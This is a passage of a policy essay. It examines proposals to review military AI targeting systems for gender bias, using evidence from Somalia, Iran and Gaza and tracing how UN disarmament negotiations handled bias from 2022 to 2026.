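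Horowitz adds that militaries have strong reasons to test their weapons, because commanders' lives depend on them. This incentive is real, but it is stronger for errors that immediately endanger their own troops, such as missing a fighter, than for errors that harm other people, such as wrongly flagging a civilian. He worries more about senior leaders who trust AI recommendations too much, which is close to Chandler's concern about overconfident operators.

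Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that refusing to use AI can also be blameworthy where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm. Chandler herself grants one possible benefit of AI, that it could record the time and place of every shot, which might make it easier to hold people to account. But such a record would not show whether the person shot was a fighter, and it would help outsiders only if the military released it.

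Even a fair comparison between soldiers and machines might not show whether AI makes attacks more precise. In the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock object that such comparisons overlook how AI changes the work of the people who use it. For example, an analyst who checks a machine's list of names is doing a different job from one who compiles the list.

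### Evidence from Somalia, Iran and Gaza

The best figures on AI-assisted targeting come from Somalia, where the Pentagon reportedly introduced Maven in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites figures from the monitoring group Airwars, which documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

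Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The actual rate was 0.52, about a third higher. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. The figures are therefore evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't show that it made them more dangerous.

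An American air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. If Bloomberg's account is right, the strike hit the site Maven had recommended, so better aim would not have saved anyone in the school.

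Gaza is the only one of the three cases with direct evidence about gender. Suchman summarises the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people from 1 to 100 by the features they shared with known militants. It marked some 37,000 people as probable militants. Responsible Statecraft relays a reported false positive rate of 10 per cent, which presumably means that about 3,700 of those people were wrongly marked, since a tenth of Gaza's civilians would be far more people than the whole list. Israeli sources said the army dropped unguided bombs on the homes of alleged militants, so these attacks were often imprecise in the ordinary military sense too.

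A military spokesman said early in the war that the emphasis was on damage, not accuracy, so Gaza is a poor test of what AI could do for an army trying hard to spare civilians. But it does show how an army under pressure can use gender as a check. One of Abraham's sources said he spent roughly 20 seconds on each target to confirm that the person was male, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad do not allow women to fight.

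The check was a reasonable way to rule women out and may have saved some of them, but it could not distinguish male civilians from male fighters. It would remove none of the 95 civilians among the 140 men on the list in the worked example.

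## Her proposed review, and what states did about bias from 2022 to 2026

Chandler wants people to check the machine itself before anyone uses it, whereas in Gaza, analysts checked a person's gender after the machine had made its list.

### The review as a procedure

In her December 2021 report, Chandler proposes a gender-based review, an independent check of how a military AI system represents and responds to gender and of how its makers reduced any harm. Its parts are spread over two chapters. In order, they are roughly these:

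1. Developers document each data set: why they collected it, what it contains, how they gathered it and what they recommend using it for.
2. Testers measure how well the system works by gender, age and race, and for combinations of these.
3. They use scenarios that differ from the training data, so that the system can't pass on familiar material alone.
4. Independent evaluators verify the results. At least one of them studies gender, and the team hears from people who will use the system.
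5. Operators receive the findings, along with training in how the model can go wrong.
6. The military protects the data until it disposes of the system, because a leak could harm the people whom the data describe.

The review would cover all military AI, including recruitment and logistics software. Chandler thinks the review is especially important for systems meant to do good, such as those used in relief work. For systems that identify people, she also wants an international committee of experts to look for assumptions specific to the makers' culture.

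The first two steps come from civilian research. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets, an idea borrowed from the electronics industry, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed similar cards for finished models. Chandler doesn't expect paperwork to be enough, citing a study of AI principles in Ireland and the United Kingdom which found that ethics guidelines mostly reassured investors and the public. She therefore wants regulation to back up the review, and somebody held responsible when a system causes harm.

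Much of this is ordinary good engineering, but testing combinations requires many people. To be 95 per cent sure that a system's error rate for one group is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 people from that group, even if the system makes no mistakes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing 60 combinations of gender, skin type and age would therefore take about 18,000 people. A defence ministry could manage this for a face classifier, but to test whether a system can tell fighters from civilians, the ministry would need recordings of people whose true status it knew, made in conditions similar to war.

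The larger gap is that the review doesn't say how accurate a model must be to pass. Chandler asks who decides whether a model is accurate enough, but she doesn't answer. Equal error rates would be a poor standard by themselves. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian men as fighters and 1 per cent of civilian women. Among 1,000 of each, it flags 110 civilians. An engineer could make the rates equal by raising the women's to 10 per cent, but that would increase the total to 200 and make nobody safer. A sensible standard would limit both the error rate for each group and the gap between groups.

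Chandler also doesn't discuss secrecy. Few militaries would willingly show a targeting model to an international committee, and they would most closely guard the systems that most need outside review.

### The questions from resolution 1325

Chandler supplements these tests with questions drawn from Security Council resolution 1325 of 2000, which began the UN's Women, Peace and Security agenda. How does military AI account for women's participation and representation? Did the designers consider conflict prevention? Does the model protect human rights, and equally for women, men, girls and boys? How would military AI deal with relief and recovery after a conflict?

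Error rates can help answer the question about equal protection, but the question about prevention is much harder to use. The maker of an attack drone can reply that a strong army deters war, and a reviewer would have no way to show that the answer is wrong. These questions fit better in a country's military AI strategy, where Chandler also puts them, because at that stage a ministry is still deciding what to build and can choose not to build a system of this kind at all.

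### Her position on bans

Chandler supports several limits that others had proposed by 2021, and she doesn't offer her review as a substitute for banning weapons. The ICRC wanted states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous targeting of people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control and weapons that use sensors to target people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, wanted moratoriums on the sale and use of AI until adequate safeguards existed.

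Chandler considers a ban on autonomous weapons insufficient because it would leave out every other military use of AI. It might not cover a program that recommends targets to a human officer, and it would not cover one that ranks recruits. So she wants moratoriums or bans on any military AI that could continue or worsen gender-based harms.

Read strictly, that standard would ban most of the software she wants to review, because by her own account almost any model that learns from data about people has this potential. Read more narrowly, it would ban only systems whose makers could not reduce the harms reviewers found. This would give the review some force, but Chandler never connects the two proposals this way.

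### Should anyone fix a biased weapon?

Chandler admits that ethical design is "at once important and contradictory" when the system selects targets, because the system must do a good job of representing people it may help to kill. She sees no simple technological fix.

The case for fixing the bias begins with armies' existing use of AI to find targets. If a system would mistake a civilian man for a fighter, he is better off if someone corrects the system. A hidden error against one group also makes it harder for an army to obey the rule of distinction between civilians and fighters. Testing can provide evidence for refusing a weapon.

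However, a weapon that passes a review comes with a certificate. Its maker can advertise it as fair, and a government can answer objections to machines that kill people by citing its error rates. Correcting bias also has a drawback, because collecting more data on a population that may become the enemy is hard to distinguish from surveillance.

The objection is strong against a review that can only recommend improvements, and much weaker against one that can refuse a weapon. A reviewer who cannot refuse a weapon does help to sell it, which is another reason the missing pass mark matters. But opponents of these weapons have not won a ban. If a state will field the system anyway, opposing the review too leaves civilians who are wrongly flagged with no protection. Chandler's combination of bans and reviews is a reasonable response, although she does not finish working out how the two fit together.

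### What happened in Geneva, 2022–2024

After the 2021 dispute over wording, delegations kept raising gender bias in the GGE, but the final documents of 2022 and 2023 did not mention it, according to UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet on gender and autonomous weapons. In May 2023 the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias, and Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Mexico wanted states to prevent bias, not merely mitigate it. In its report that year, the GGE instead encouraged states to reduce "unintended bias" in AI and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

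The supporters tried again in March 2024 with a working paper, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. Sources differ on how many states sponsored it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists six: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. UNIDIR's announcement for an event that August, *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), and Cho's slides for the event, which have the same title (2024), refer to a group of ten. More states may have signed after March. Austria and Luxembourg, which are not among the six, helped host the August event, but that doesn't prove they sponsored the paper.

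Even the shorter list shows some change, since it includes Canada, Costa Rica and Germany, which were not among the thirteen states that backed the disputed sentence in August 2021.

The six states and UNIDIR also held an event during the March session. Geneva Internet Platform's *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (2024) describes the event as being about gender-specific oversights in developing, deploying and regulating military AI. One speaker was Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark. Bode (2024) named Chandler's report as the main exception to a general neglect of bias in research on military AI.

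Bode also supplied some of the support missing from Chandler's argument from civilian AI. She gave two reasons why civilian findings should carry over to military systems: civilian technology companies increasingly work with militaries, and both kinds of system use the same techniques. She added that military data may be worse because they may cover only one conflict and one type of operation. These are good reasons to expect bias in military systems, but they are not measurements of it.

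Bode mainly argued that technical remedies, such as rebalancing the data, will not be enough. She pointed out that some systems had worked acceptably in testing before researchers showed they were biased, which supports Chandler's demand for independent tests on unfamiliar material. Bode also wanted to change discriminatory attitudes and the professional culture of engineering. That may be right in the long run, but it does little to help an official who must approve or reject a system this year. Technical work can also achieve a good deal in the meantime. The companies in the *Gender Shades* audit cut their errors on darker-skinned women within the year.

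Resistance continued in the meetings. In *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, Acheson (2024) accused the American delegation of trying to qualify notions such as bias and discrimination, and praised the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, for answering it. *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), an InterAgency Institute project funded by the Stop Killer Robots campaign, mapped the 2024 transcripts and identified deadlocks over how to put human control, bias and risk into practice.

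By August, the hosts of the second event were saying that concrete ways of reducing bias in military AI had received too little study and discussion. Chandler had published her procedure almost three years earlier, and states had not adopted it.

### What can be traced to Chandler

The GGE had listed bias for further consideration in 2019, so Chandler did not put it on the group's agenda. Her own part consists of the 2021 report and its launch event, her current fellowship at UNIDIR, and a role in HuMach, a project at Bode's university.

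Her influence is clearest within UNIDIR. The 2024 factsheet links to her report and repeats part of it almost word for word, including the point that there is no neutral category of "human", so military AI must be open about how it responds to human diversity. Shimona Mohan, one of the factsheet's two authors, had commented on Chandler's report before it was published.

In the factsheet, UNIDIR also changes her proposal, recommending gender reviews within the legal reviews that states already carry out on new weapons. This is more practical because many countries have the officials and procedures in place. But Chandler wanted independent reviewers, and states conduct their own legal reviews. The Russian delegation argued in March 2024 that states need not publish the results. A weapons review would also leave out software for recruitment and relief.

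The factsheet also wrongly presents the Berkeley list of biased systems as a sample of AI systems in general, which would have given diplomats a false idea of how common bias is.

### The two paragraphs on bias in 2026

From 2024 the GGE worked on a rolling text, a draft that its Chair revised from session to session. The group aimed to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument on LAWS, without deciding whether it would be binding. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 to September 2025, and further revisions followed in December 2025 and June 2026.

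When delegates met for the last session under this mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, two paragraphs of the draft dealt with bias. Paragraph 41 recommended measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias as much as possible, including bias in data sets and AI models. Paragraph 42 recommended the same for automation bias. Two United Nations transcripts record what delegations wanted to do with these paragraphs. The automatic transcript in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers Wednesday morning, and the second covers that afternoon.

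| Delegation | Position on paragraphs 41 and 42 |
|---|---|
| United States | Limit both to bias that raises the risk to civilians or civilian objects; drop "prevent" and "as much as possible" |
| Ukraine | Replace "should" with "must", because precautions in attack are a duty |
| Peru, supported by Panama | Replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible" in paragraph 41 |
| Norway | Keep both; mention risk to civilians only as an example |
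| Turkey | Accept both, provided that they don't discourage AI that can withstand jamming |
| Armenia, Chile, India, Mozambique, Spain | Keep or support both |

All three states that had opposed the 2021 sentence had shifted. India, which had argued that correct programming could remove any bias, now said the paragraphs contained "very important concepts". The United States wanted to rewrite them rather than delete them. Russia commented on about ten other paragraphs that day but raised no objection to these two.

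But no state mentioned gender or race in discussing them. Canada and the Philippines, which had asked for such words in 2023, both spoke but did not ask again. Only Stop Killer Robots named sexism, racism and ableism, and it said the response must include a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. The states' silence may have been tactical. They had three days left, the Chair was pressing for consensus, and a request to add gender could have reopened a paragraph that everyone seemed able to accept. Even so, after five years of talks that had kept the word "bias", states were no longer naming the people it might harm.

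The word "unintended" may also limit what the paragraph covers. Bias is unintended when a developer trains a model on mistaken data and it flags too many men, but not when a commander deliberately treats every man of military age as a suspect. Chandler's example from Afghanistan, where soldiers used gender and age in deciding whom they could target, could therefore fall outside the paragraph.

The American rewording of paragraph 41 would narrow it further, to bias that makes a weapon more likely to identify, select and engage civilians or civilian objects. A civilian man whom the system mistakes for a fighter would clearly be covered. The woman near a fortification in Chandler's other example might not be, since the weapon selects the fortification and never detects her. The American version of paragraph 42 refers more broadly to harm to civilians, and using that phrase in paragraph 41 would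 solve the problem. Norway was right to resist treating civilian harm as the only purpose, although it was willing to compromise.

On Thursday the Chair circulated a new draft. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru welcomed its provisions on unintentional bias and automation bias, so the draft had kept both. It had dropped the requirement that a weapon's workings be explainable, and Chile and Stop Killer Robots objected. Italy had argued the day before that developers and users need to understand how a system reaches its results to find and correct its biases. Without such an explanation, a state could still test error rates for each group, but it would have more trouble finding the cause of any difference between them.

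The GGE's task was to prepare elements for the treaty's next Review Conference, not to make law. According to the United Nations transcript of the March session, the conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The Chair reminded delegates that only the conference could decide what came next. Unless states agree on binding rules, each government can decide whether to test its weapons for gender bias and whether to disclose the results.
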